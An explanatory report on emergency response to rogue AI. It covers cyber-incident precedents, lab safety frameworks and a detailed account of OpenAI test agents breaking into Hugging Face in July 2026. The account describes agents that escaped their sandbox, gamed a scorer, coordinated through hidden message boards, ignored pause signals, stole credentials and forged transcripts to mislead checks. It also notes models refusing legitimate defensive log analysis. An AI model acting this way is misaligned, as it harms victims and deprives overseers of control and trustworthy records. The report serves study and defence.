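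### SolarWinds

The best-known use of the system began in December 2020. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that monitors computer networks. Russian intelligence officers had broken into the company and hidden a backdoor in Orion's updates, which customers began installing in March 2020. About 18,000 customers received the altered software. The attackers then chose far fewer to exploit, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

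Government sensors did not catch the intrusion. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered it after noticing that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. On 8 December it announced that attackers had stolen the hacking tools it used to test clients' defences. By 13 December it had traced the break-in to Orion and published the details. The Justice Department had come close to finding the backdoor months earlier. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the department noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and called in outside investigators, who contacted SolarWinds. The company's engineers found no flaw, and the inquiry petered out.

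On the day FireEye published its findings, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion. Three days later, on 16 December, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that they had formed a Unified Coordination Group, with support from the National Security Agency. That was reasonably quick for assembling several agencies, but the attackers had already had about nine months.

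The order to disconnect was the most forceful step anyone in government took that week. CISA issued it under its existing power over civilian agencies' networks, so it did not apply to private companies, which were most of Orion's users. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy carried out the closest thing to an emergency shutdown. The backdoor was written to stop running if its control domain pointed to certain internet addresses, so the companies took over the domain and pointed it to one of them. This disabled the backdoor wherever it was still contacting the domain, but FireEye warned that it would not remove the attackers from networks where they had already installed other ways in.

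The agencies formed a second group in March 2021, after attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, and this time the White House included private companies. The FBI then obtained a court order that let it delete the attackers' access tools from hundreds of privately owned computers without asking the owners first. The operation is a precedent for removing copies of a rogue AI model from other people's machines, but the FBI knew exactly which files to look for, the files did nothing to prevent their deletion, and the computers were in the United States. The White House stood both groups down in April.

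Congress's auditors reviewed both responses in January 2022. Agencies told them working with companies had made the response more efficient and a central forum had improved coordination. The agencies also said that sharing information with each other was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had kept too few logs for investigators to reconstruct what the attackers had done. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2023 that CISA had lacked enough staff, secure workspace and backup communications. The researchers who met in November 1988 had already asked for an emergency channel separate from the network under attack. An AI lab would need one even more, since an agent inside its systems might be able to read staff messages about how to stop it.

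In May 2021 President Biden ordered a new Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the boards that investigate air crashes, to begin with SolarWinds. The board instead studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never carried out what should have been the most thorough review of SolarWinds. The government therefore has no independent account of whether its coordination group shortened the incident. Most of the steps that visibly limited the damage came from FireEye, from other companies, or from CISA using its own powers. The group may well have helped with investigation and attribution, but SolarWinds is fairly weak evidence that a coordinating body can contain an attack.

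### The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which adapts this kind of cooperation to attacks on AI systems. It grew out of two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which companies and agencies talked through AI security incidents. The playbook calls for voluntary reports on when and how a company noticed an incident, which models and systems are affected, any technical traces of the attacker, and the company's response so far. The reports go to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA unit that works with industry. Its staff analyse them and can pass warnings to other agencies, companies and foreign partners. The sender marks how widely the information may be shared.

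A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, shields companies from some lawsuits over the information they share, exempts that information from public-records requests, and limits how regulators can use it. The law also allows rival labs to exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law.

Both the unit and the law have since become less dependable. The collaborative went from more than 100 staff supplied by its main contractor to 10 after the contract ran out in July 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) adds that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce and that companies are less sure whom to give threat information to. Directive 41 was meant to settle almost the same complaint. One CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the people the agency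 should be supporting "don't trust us". Because CISA relies on voluntary reports, this distrust may hurt it more than the loss of staff.

The 2015 law lapsed in 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with gaps between them. It expires again on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants limits on CISA to protect free speech in return for his support. A lab that discovered a theft during a gap could still call the agency, but its lawyers would have reason to delay the call.

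### Stolen weights and attacking models

Some parts of the CERT model transfer to AI better than others. Coordinated disclosure works because it ends with a fix, and every machine that installs it is safe from that flaw. No comparable fix makes stolen weights safe, because the thief has no reason to install an update.

CERTs have some experience with irreversible losses. FireEye could not get its stolen hacking tools back, so it published more than 300 countermeasures that helped other organisations detect or block them. After the theft of a model, a lab could similarly tell defenders which kinds of attack the model is good at, share software flaws it has already found, and describe how to recognise its output. These measures would help less than FireEye's did, because a capable model can write new tools when the old ones stop working. But they would give defenders a head start, and the lab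 could prepare most of the material before any theft.

A deeper problem is that CERTs assume the software's owner is either a victim or a helper. An AI developer can also be the source of the attack, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Directive 41 has no obvious place for such a company. Federal responders generally defer to the "affected entity" on whether to notify other companies and the public. That is sensible when the company is a victim protecting its reputation, but if its own model is attacking others, deferring to it would give a large say in who gets warned to the party with the most reason to keep quiet. Criminal investigators handle threat response, and a developer might hesitate to report its own model to the FBI.

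The 2015 law has a similar limit. It protects the sharing of information about cyber threats, which would probably cover a model that is breaking into another company's servers but probably not one that deceives its testers or hides its abilities, even though other labs would want to know.

Developers will sometimes give warning themselves. Morris, who was responsible for the worm and knew more about it than anyone, tried to warn people within hours, but the message arrived too late to help. A reporting desk for AI should make reporting easy, with a phone number that is answered at night and some protection for developers that report promptly. It should also accept reports from victims and outside researchers, so that warnings do not depend on the developer's willingness to give them.

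Gekker and colleagues argue that older security practices cannot fully deal with AI systems, partly because an agent may turn against the infrastructure it runs on. Yet the experts they consulted ranked sharing information and incident reports second among all AI security priorities. These views are compatible because most AI emergencies will probably look like ordinary cyber incidents at first. Somebody will see a strange login, a large transfer of data or a program running where it should not be, and may not know for the first few hours whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent is behind it. A separate AI emergency office that waited for proof of AI involvement would not respond during those hours.

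It therefore makes sense for security teams and CERTs to keep taking the first report. They would need a short list of signs that an incident is more than they can handle, such as access to the servers that store a lab's weights, or an intruder that works at machine speed across many accounts. They would also need the phone number of someone who can order a shutdown. In the United States, a CERT that saw those signs could alert the FBI, CISA and the White House within minutes, but Directive 41 gives none of them a new power to make a private company stop its model.

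## What the labs' published safety frameworks say about emergencies

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI lab explains which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them, and which safeguards such a model needs. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Twelve developers have such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. California has required the largest labs to publish one since January 2026. The frameworks are probably the best public evidence of who decides what inside a lab, but labs wrote them mainly to govern the release of new models, and they contain little about emergencies.

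### The first toolkit

The first detailed proposal for emergencies also appeared in September 2023. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, asked what a lab should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Testing may have missed a danger, or users may have found a way to make the model more capable than the version the lab tested. They proposed five kinds of correction, which a lab can combine:

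- Restrict users, for example by blocking particular people or groups.
- Limit how often anyone can use the model, such as the number of outputs per hour.
- Restrict what the model can do, by filtering its outputs or shortening the text it can take in.
- Prohibit some uses, such as high-stakes applications.
- Shut the model down, which can mean withdrawing it from the market or even destroying it.

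Customers come to depend on a model, so a lab whose only option is a complete shutdown has reason to wait until it is sure. Milder steps, such as lowering an hourly limit, let a lab act on a suspicion.

In one example, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, which makes AI agents practical for many more users. Journalists then reveal that someone is using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents are stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The security team's manager alerts the head of information security and calls an emergency meeting. The team follows an existing playbook for this situation and restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a prepared list, such as emergency services. It also notifies customers, government agencies and other labs. The company lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the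 attackers and adding safeguards.

The prepared list is a small detail, but without one a lab may have to cut off everybody, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Most of the work in this scheme comes before an incident. O'Brien and colleagues want labs to study the likely threats, set triggers, build the tools for each correction, decide who has authority to use them, and arrange alternatives for customers. They also want contracts to state that the lab may restrict the model, and they recommend a dedicated team modelled on security operations centres, which companies typically staff around the clock.

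They concede that the corrections work only while the lab controls access to the model, so they can't be used on models whose weights have been openly published or, by the same logic, stolen. Automated systems can fail quickly, and skilled attackers or the model itself may evade monitoring. Withdrawing a model can also damage a lab's finances and reputation, create legal risks and let a less careful rival get ahead. The toolkit also covers only deployed models. Events in 2026 exposed this gap when the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, where there were no customers to restrict.

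Labs have since adopted the milder corrections most fully, probably because they also need them against everyday misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists output filters, usage limits, identity checks and bans among possible safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, also covered more drastic steps. If Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards for a model, it might block some responses or switch to a weaker model for certain subjects. If that was not enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public list of non-binding security plans from October 2024, which include fake model weights to expose intruders and playbooks for investigating automated alerts.

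Software companies have started to sell similar tools. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials the agents need. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if an agent tries to evade it.

### What the current frameworks provide

OpenAI has two relevant documents. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is a voluntary safety policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, from July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April.

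In the table below, "silent" means the document has no provision on the point. The Anthropic column covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law, which it says covers how the company protects weights and responds to safety incidents.

| | OpenAI, both frameworks | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may halt a model or training run? | The chief executive or a person they designate; the board may reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development and deployment; silent on emergencies | An unnamed "governance function" approves deployments; silent on halting them |
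| On what trigger? | A model reaches "Critical" capability, or a risk of severe harm develops rapidly | Conditions that depend on competitors; silent on incidents | Test results reach an alert threshold, which leads to a response plan but not necessarily a halt |
| Within what time? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Who must be told? | Authorities, where the law requires it | The board, about confirmed breaches of the policy that pose a material safety risk; silent on telling outsiders about incidents | Governments, as an aim, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
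| Does it cover weight theft? | Prevention in some detail; a separate cybersecurity plan covers the response | Prevention; silent on the response | Prevention; round-the-clock incident response appears as an example |
| Does it cover unauthorised action by a model? | Yes, with the response left to a separate safety incident plan | Monitoring and risk reports; silent on the response | Monitoring and risk assessments; silent on the response |
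| Does it promise drills? | No; OpenAI gave them lower priority in 2025 | Silent; the 2025 version promised them | Silent |

No lab commits in these documents to stopping anything within a set time. OpenAI adopted a 30-minute limit for responders after the Hugging Face intrusion, but the limit is not in either of its frameworks.

### What sets off a response

Most of the triggers concern what a model can do, which a lab usually learns from tests. Under its strictest rule, OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards for that level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. After specifying the safeguards, OpenAI must also put them in place, but its own management decides whether they are good enough.

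This rule became a practical matter in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. That is fast for a judgement about a model's abilities, and outsiders got an early warning.

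It was arguable whether the halt applied to Astra, because it covers models that have reached the threshold, and OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models in this position as having crossed a threshold, out of caution. By that standard, the halt should have applied to Astra at least until OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards. The 2025 framework doesn't include these safeguards, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level.

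Capability tests are a poor way to detect most emergencies, because a thief can steal a model that is below every capability threshold, and an agent can misbehave without being the most capable of its kind. Of these documents, OpenAI's governance framework deals most directly with events. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, which would cover an escape like the one in July. Reports of events can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate internal teams.

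Response teams investigate the incident and contain it "if necessary". The published summary doesn't specify whether they should contain it before they understand the cause. If an agent is already inside another company's network, that choice could matter more than anything else in the plan. Under OpenAI's newer protocol, pausing comes first.

Whether Anthropic will delay development depends partly on its rivals. It will delay if it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research but cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases it may still pause, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The original policy was stricter. It committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate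 safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. That is a serious argument about pauses that last months, but a weak reason to leave out emergency stops, because a lab that stops a model for an hour to check an alarm barely falls behind its competitors.

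Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant as early warnings. When a model reaches one, the company writes a response plan, which usually adds safeguards but can adjust the threshold if the danger still seems distant. A lower threshold applies to models that might be stealthy enough to get around basic oversight. For these, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risks and may monitor the model's written reasoning during risky internal work. The framework does not include instructions for staff when this monitoring detects a problem.

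Monitoring can also miss misbehaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and the monitoring caught only eight reliably. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the result may not reflect ordinary misbehaviour. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which now have patches. Because detection is so uneven, labs also need to take reports from outsiders seriously, and at least OpenAI's framework provides for this.

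### Who could act within an hour

The decision-making bodies in the frameworks suit model releases, where there is time to weigh evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of company leaders appointed by senior management for one-year terms. It reads one report on a new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and does not have to wait for the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

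OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one provision for urgent cases. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the company can request a fast-track review, and the chair of its Safety Advisory Group should coordinate an immediate reaction with management. This could work within an hour if everyone involved can be reached, but OpenAI sets no time limit and names no substitute if the chair is unavailable.

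Anthropic gives considerable power to one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts and receives reports that the company has broken its policy. One person can act faster than a committee, but most of these duties are carried out over weeks or months. The officer and the chief executive approve Anthropic's risk reports, which appear every three to six months, and outside reviewers get 30 days to comment. The policy does not provide for a deputy or an on-call rota. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, receives regular briefings and must approve some risk reports, but the policy gives it no role in responding to an incident.

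Google DeepMind's framework does not name any person or committee. Its single paragraph on governance mentions clearly defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures" without describing them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google runs some of the world's largest computer systems and presumably has detailed internal procedures, but a government official or a rival lab could not learn from the framework whom to call.

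On-call security staff are the people most likely to act in the first hour. OpenAI requires round-the-clock cover for models that reach its "High" level of capability, one step below Critical. Incident command puts the first officer to arrive in charge, but none of the three labs' documents gives a duty engineer similar authority to shut down a model. OpenAI could grant that authority without changing its framework, since the chief executive may designate someone else to make final decisions. A lab could also use such a clause to prepare for a night when its chief executive is unreachable, provided somebody makes the designation beforehand.

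The slower bodies would be more useful for deciding when to restart. After responders have ended a run, somebody has to judge whether the company understands the cause and whether the safeguards are now good enough. These bodies already make a similar judgment before a release, so labs could assign restart decisions to the Safety Advisory Group or the Responsible Scaling Officer in advance. Both report to, or share decisions with, a chief executive who wants the product back online, so a restart after a serious incident probably also needs the board's approval.

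### Drills and "the day after"

Incident command depends on rehearsal, which Anthropic promised in 2025. Under the heading "Readiness", version 2.2 of its policy committed the company to developing procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving weights, and dealing with severe flaws in a released model, if necessary by restricting access. Anthropic also promised exercises to test these procedures. Version 3.4 contains no such clause. Anthropic may well still hold the exercises, but if it stops, the public can no longer point to a commitment in the policy.

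The change log of OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes the decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is a good test of whether a safeguard holds, but it does not show whether staff know what to do after the safeguard has failed, for example whether the person on call at 3 a.m. can find someone with permission to revoke an agent's access.

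OpenAI had taken part in at least one exercise by then. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a federal tabletop exercise that June at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. The exercise treated AI mainly as the target, and participants said an attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from a typical hack.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that, by October 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts critical infrastructure such as banks, telecommunications, power and water. According to the report, many in the industry expected a major AI incident within six to twelve months.

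The reported scenarios give some support to the objection that executives are rehearsing for the political backlash more than for containing a model. If the power is already out when the exercise begins, the best opportunity to stop the model has probably passed, and much of a chief executive's remaining work is dealing with governments, customers and the press. The objection is plausible but unproven, because the scenarios include little detail about what the participants had to do.

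Rehearsing the backlash is also worthwhile because political leaders would probably step in, as they did after the Deepwater Horizon spill. An executive who has practised talking to a frightened government is less likely to promise something the engineers cannot deliver.

Talking through a containment procedure is no substitute for a drill, because it would not reveal whether the procedure is out of date. The drill needs different people: the security staff on duty, the engineers who can end a run, and someone from the cloud provider. They should shut down a test agent and revoke its credentials.

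## OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July, nine days after the first breach, OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible, although its staff had seen related behaviour as early as May. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published long accounts, so this is probably the best-documented case of a developer responding to unauthorised action by its own model.

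The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of about 900 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

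### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, and many of them were not allowed to use the internet. In May, some began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service that supplies software packages, and found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security incident in early July still did not know about the agents' messages or their significance.

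On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for this advice. One possible explanation is that staff regard escapes from sandboxes (isolated test environments) as a kind of software bug, and so may not see one as a reason to stop work. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee as saying, "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them".

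This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion. The responders knew which test was involved and roughly what the agents were doing, and they had two weeks before the first breach of Hugging Face.

### From the outage to the last checkpoint

OpenAI's event log gives exact times for many of the later steps. The table shows how long each one took and what it depended on. All times are UTC.

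| From | To | Interval | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package service fails, late on 4 July | Security incident opened, 5 July, 19:50 | Less than a day | Staff repairing the service had to notice signs of an intruder |
| Incident opened | Rebuilt service online, 6 July, 01:16 | 5 hours 26 minutes | Engineers had to replace the service and close the known route in |
| Rebuilt service online | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes | OpenAI had to decide to resume the tests, which it did on 7 July |
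| Internet access | First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4½ hours | No decision; nobody at OpenAI had noticed |
| First breach | Last recorded action there, 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 9½ hours | Hugging Face had to shut the agents out |
| Last recorded action | Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | About 3 days | Hugging Face had to work out what had happened |
| Disclosure | OpenAI's enquiry as a customer, 17 July | 1 day | OpenAI had to decide to ask whether its own data was affected |
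| Enquiry | OpenAI's own alert, 19 July, 12:03 | About 2 days | A security tool had to detect new activity inside OpenAI |
| Alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Responders had to trace the alert to ExploitGym and decide to end the runs |
| Tests being stopped | Link to Hugging Face found, 20 July | Less than a day and a half | The two companies had to compare stolen credentials |
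| Link found | Workloads of the model family reported shut down, 23 July | 3 days | OpenAI had to decide to stop the models as well as the test |
| Workloads reported shut down | All training and inference of the main model stopped, 25 July | 2 days | OpenAI had to extend the stop to every use of the model and its derivatives |
| Main model stopped | One more checkpoint found and shut down, 29 July | 4 days | Staff had to find a copy that the earlier shutdown had missed |

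The technical work on 5 and 6 July was quick. Responders took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they treated the incident mainly as a fault in one piece of software. The people in charge did not know what the message board was for, and they erased it only as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

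OpenAI then resumed the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Restarting was arguably as damaging as the June advice not to stop. OpenAI had closed the route the agents had used without learning why they had tried to get out, and agents given the same impossible tasks found another. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

The longest delay was the eleven and a half days between the renewed internet access and the alert of 19 July, and it involved no decision. OpenAI already used AI models to read many of its agents' written reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but it did not run these monitors on the ExploitGym tests. Booth's source says models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

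#### Four days to connect the two incidents

On 17 July OpenAI was in contact with Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face had said publicly the day before that the attack appeared to use an agent framework built for security research, which was a fairly strong hint that the attacker might be somebody's experiment.

The link was discovered by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If it had found that name by 17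 July, a more specific question from OpenAI could have revealed the link three days earlier.

For a week after the intrusion ended, neither company knew who was behind it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Wrongly blaming a foreign state during that week could have been nearly as bad. Officials would have had good reason to suspect one, since the attack was fast, skilled and aimed at an American AI company, and OpenAI, the only company that could have corrected them, did not yet know it was involved.

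#### Stopping the test, then the model

The alert of 19 July came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. In the five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping the tests, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. The June alert, the outage on 4 July and most of the Hugging Face intrusion also fell on weekends.

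Responders moved fast once they began. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and initially cut off all outbound network access for this kind of work.

Stopping the model took longer. OpenAI's first measures targeted the test, but the model most responsible was also in use elsewhere in the company. Staff reported its whole family shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI says all training and inference for the main model ended on 25 July, and it found another checkpoint four days after that. Without a complete list of running copies, a developer cannot be sure that it has complied with an order to stop, whether the order is its own or a government's.

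Cleaning up after the agents was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that this second model belonged to the same family as the upcoming Astra. Ending the original runs would not have prevented this, because any agent that found the leftover material could still use it.

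### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the break-in from a combination of signals that the models flagged. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nothing had combined them or raised their priority.

The date of detection is uncertain. Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Since the last recorded action was on Monday 13 July, that would put detection on Saturday 11 July. If the Journal is right, Hugging Face detected the attack almost at once and needed two days to end it. Otherwise,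 the agents went undetected for most of a weekend.

Hugging Face contained the breach alone. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test, and copied some of the company's private code.

Hugging Face staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruder had done. They first gave the logs to leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would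 normally have expected.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen passwords and attack data inside the company. AI companies could instead approve defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. But approval after an attack comes too late to help with the first analysis, and a victim may not want to depend on a supplier whose models could be involved in the attack. Preparing its own model seems safer for any company large enough to run one.

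Hugging Face also called the police, before it knew that OpenAI was involved. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier asks why prosecutors should treat the case differently from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out of the lab. One difference is that Morris released his program on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack anyone. A developer's lawyers would still consider the risk of prosecution when deciding how soon to call a victim.

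### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

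About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group, while a minority refused.

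The agents also organised themselves quickly. More than 50 had found the board within hours of the first message. One became a coordinator and assigned work to others, some of which passed parts of it on. They adopted signals such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but these often failed and some agents ignored requests to pause. The agents had in effect improvised a crude incident command system overnight, before the people who might have stopped them had connected the incidents.

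Ending a single agent's run achieves little, because its discoveries remain on the board for the other agents. Responders also have to remove the shared channel and check that no replacement appears. The agents had rebuilt theirs the same day they regained internet access.

METR also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Both companies had initially described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Responders who accepted that explanation might have expected the agents to stop once they had answers.

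METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, but it could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. If the others had not stopped, Hugging Face might have faced considerably more activity on the last day of the attack.

#### When the records are false

Investigators usually start by reading an agent's transcript, which records its reasoning, commands and results. In this case, some agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear examples in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined.

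Every example METR found was a small and fairly obvious test. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive people. The steps they took to set up the deception were also still visible. But METR could not rule out better forgeries, since a good forgery would be designed to be hard to find.

Responders therefore need at least one record that the agent cannot alter, such as the victim's logs or a cloud provider's. The comparison of credentials on 20 July was a check against such a record, and within a day it showed what OpenAI had not learned from its own records in the previous week.

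Responders also need to copy the evidence early. METR's copy of the message board dated from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over systems that held the board. The investigators thought the agents probably hadn't changed the messages, but couldn't rule it out. In an emergency, saving evidence conflicts with stopping the harm, so a playbook should assign each job beforehand. OpenAI did both on 5 July by taking the service offline and preserving its storage.

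Any count of affected systems is best treated as a minimum until someone has made these checks. The people who approve a restart should know which conclusions are based only on transcripts.

Investigators also cannot read this much material unaided. METR relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. Hugging Face avoided this problem by luck when it picked a model from an unrelated company. A lab's emergency plan could require using such a model, at least as a second check.

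More encouragingly, the agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, even while they worked hard to falsify their actions. The reasoning is therefore a valuable source for investigators and automated monitors for now, although a later model might learn to hide it.

### How much outsiders may see

In the first weeks, AI executives publicly demanded far more information than OpenAI gave. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. Delangue called for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

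OpenAI had some reason to wait, because its understanding of the incident was still changing in August. It eventually published a long report. It also gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but limited what they could investigate and publish.

The investigators could examine only seven agreed questions about the agents, covering the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

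These limits matter for judging the response because OpenAI's account of who knew what, and why the tests continued, has had no comparable independent review. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was working on OpenAI's side, alongside the lab's outside lawyers.

METR defends accepting such terms on the grounds that labs invite investigators voluntarily and could stop doing so. It admits that this concern influenced how it drafted and negotiated the report, though it stands by the conclusions. The argument is reasonable for a single voluntary review, but it is also a good reason not to let a lab decide after each incident how much anyone may examine.

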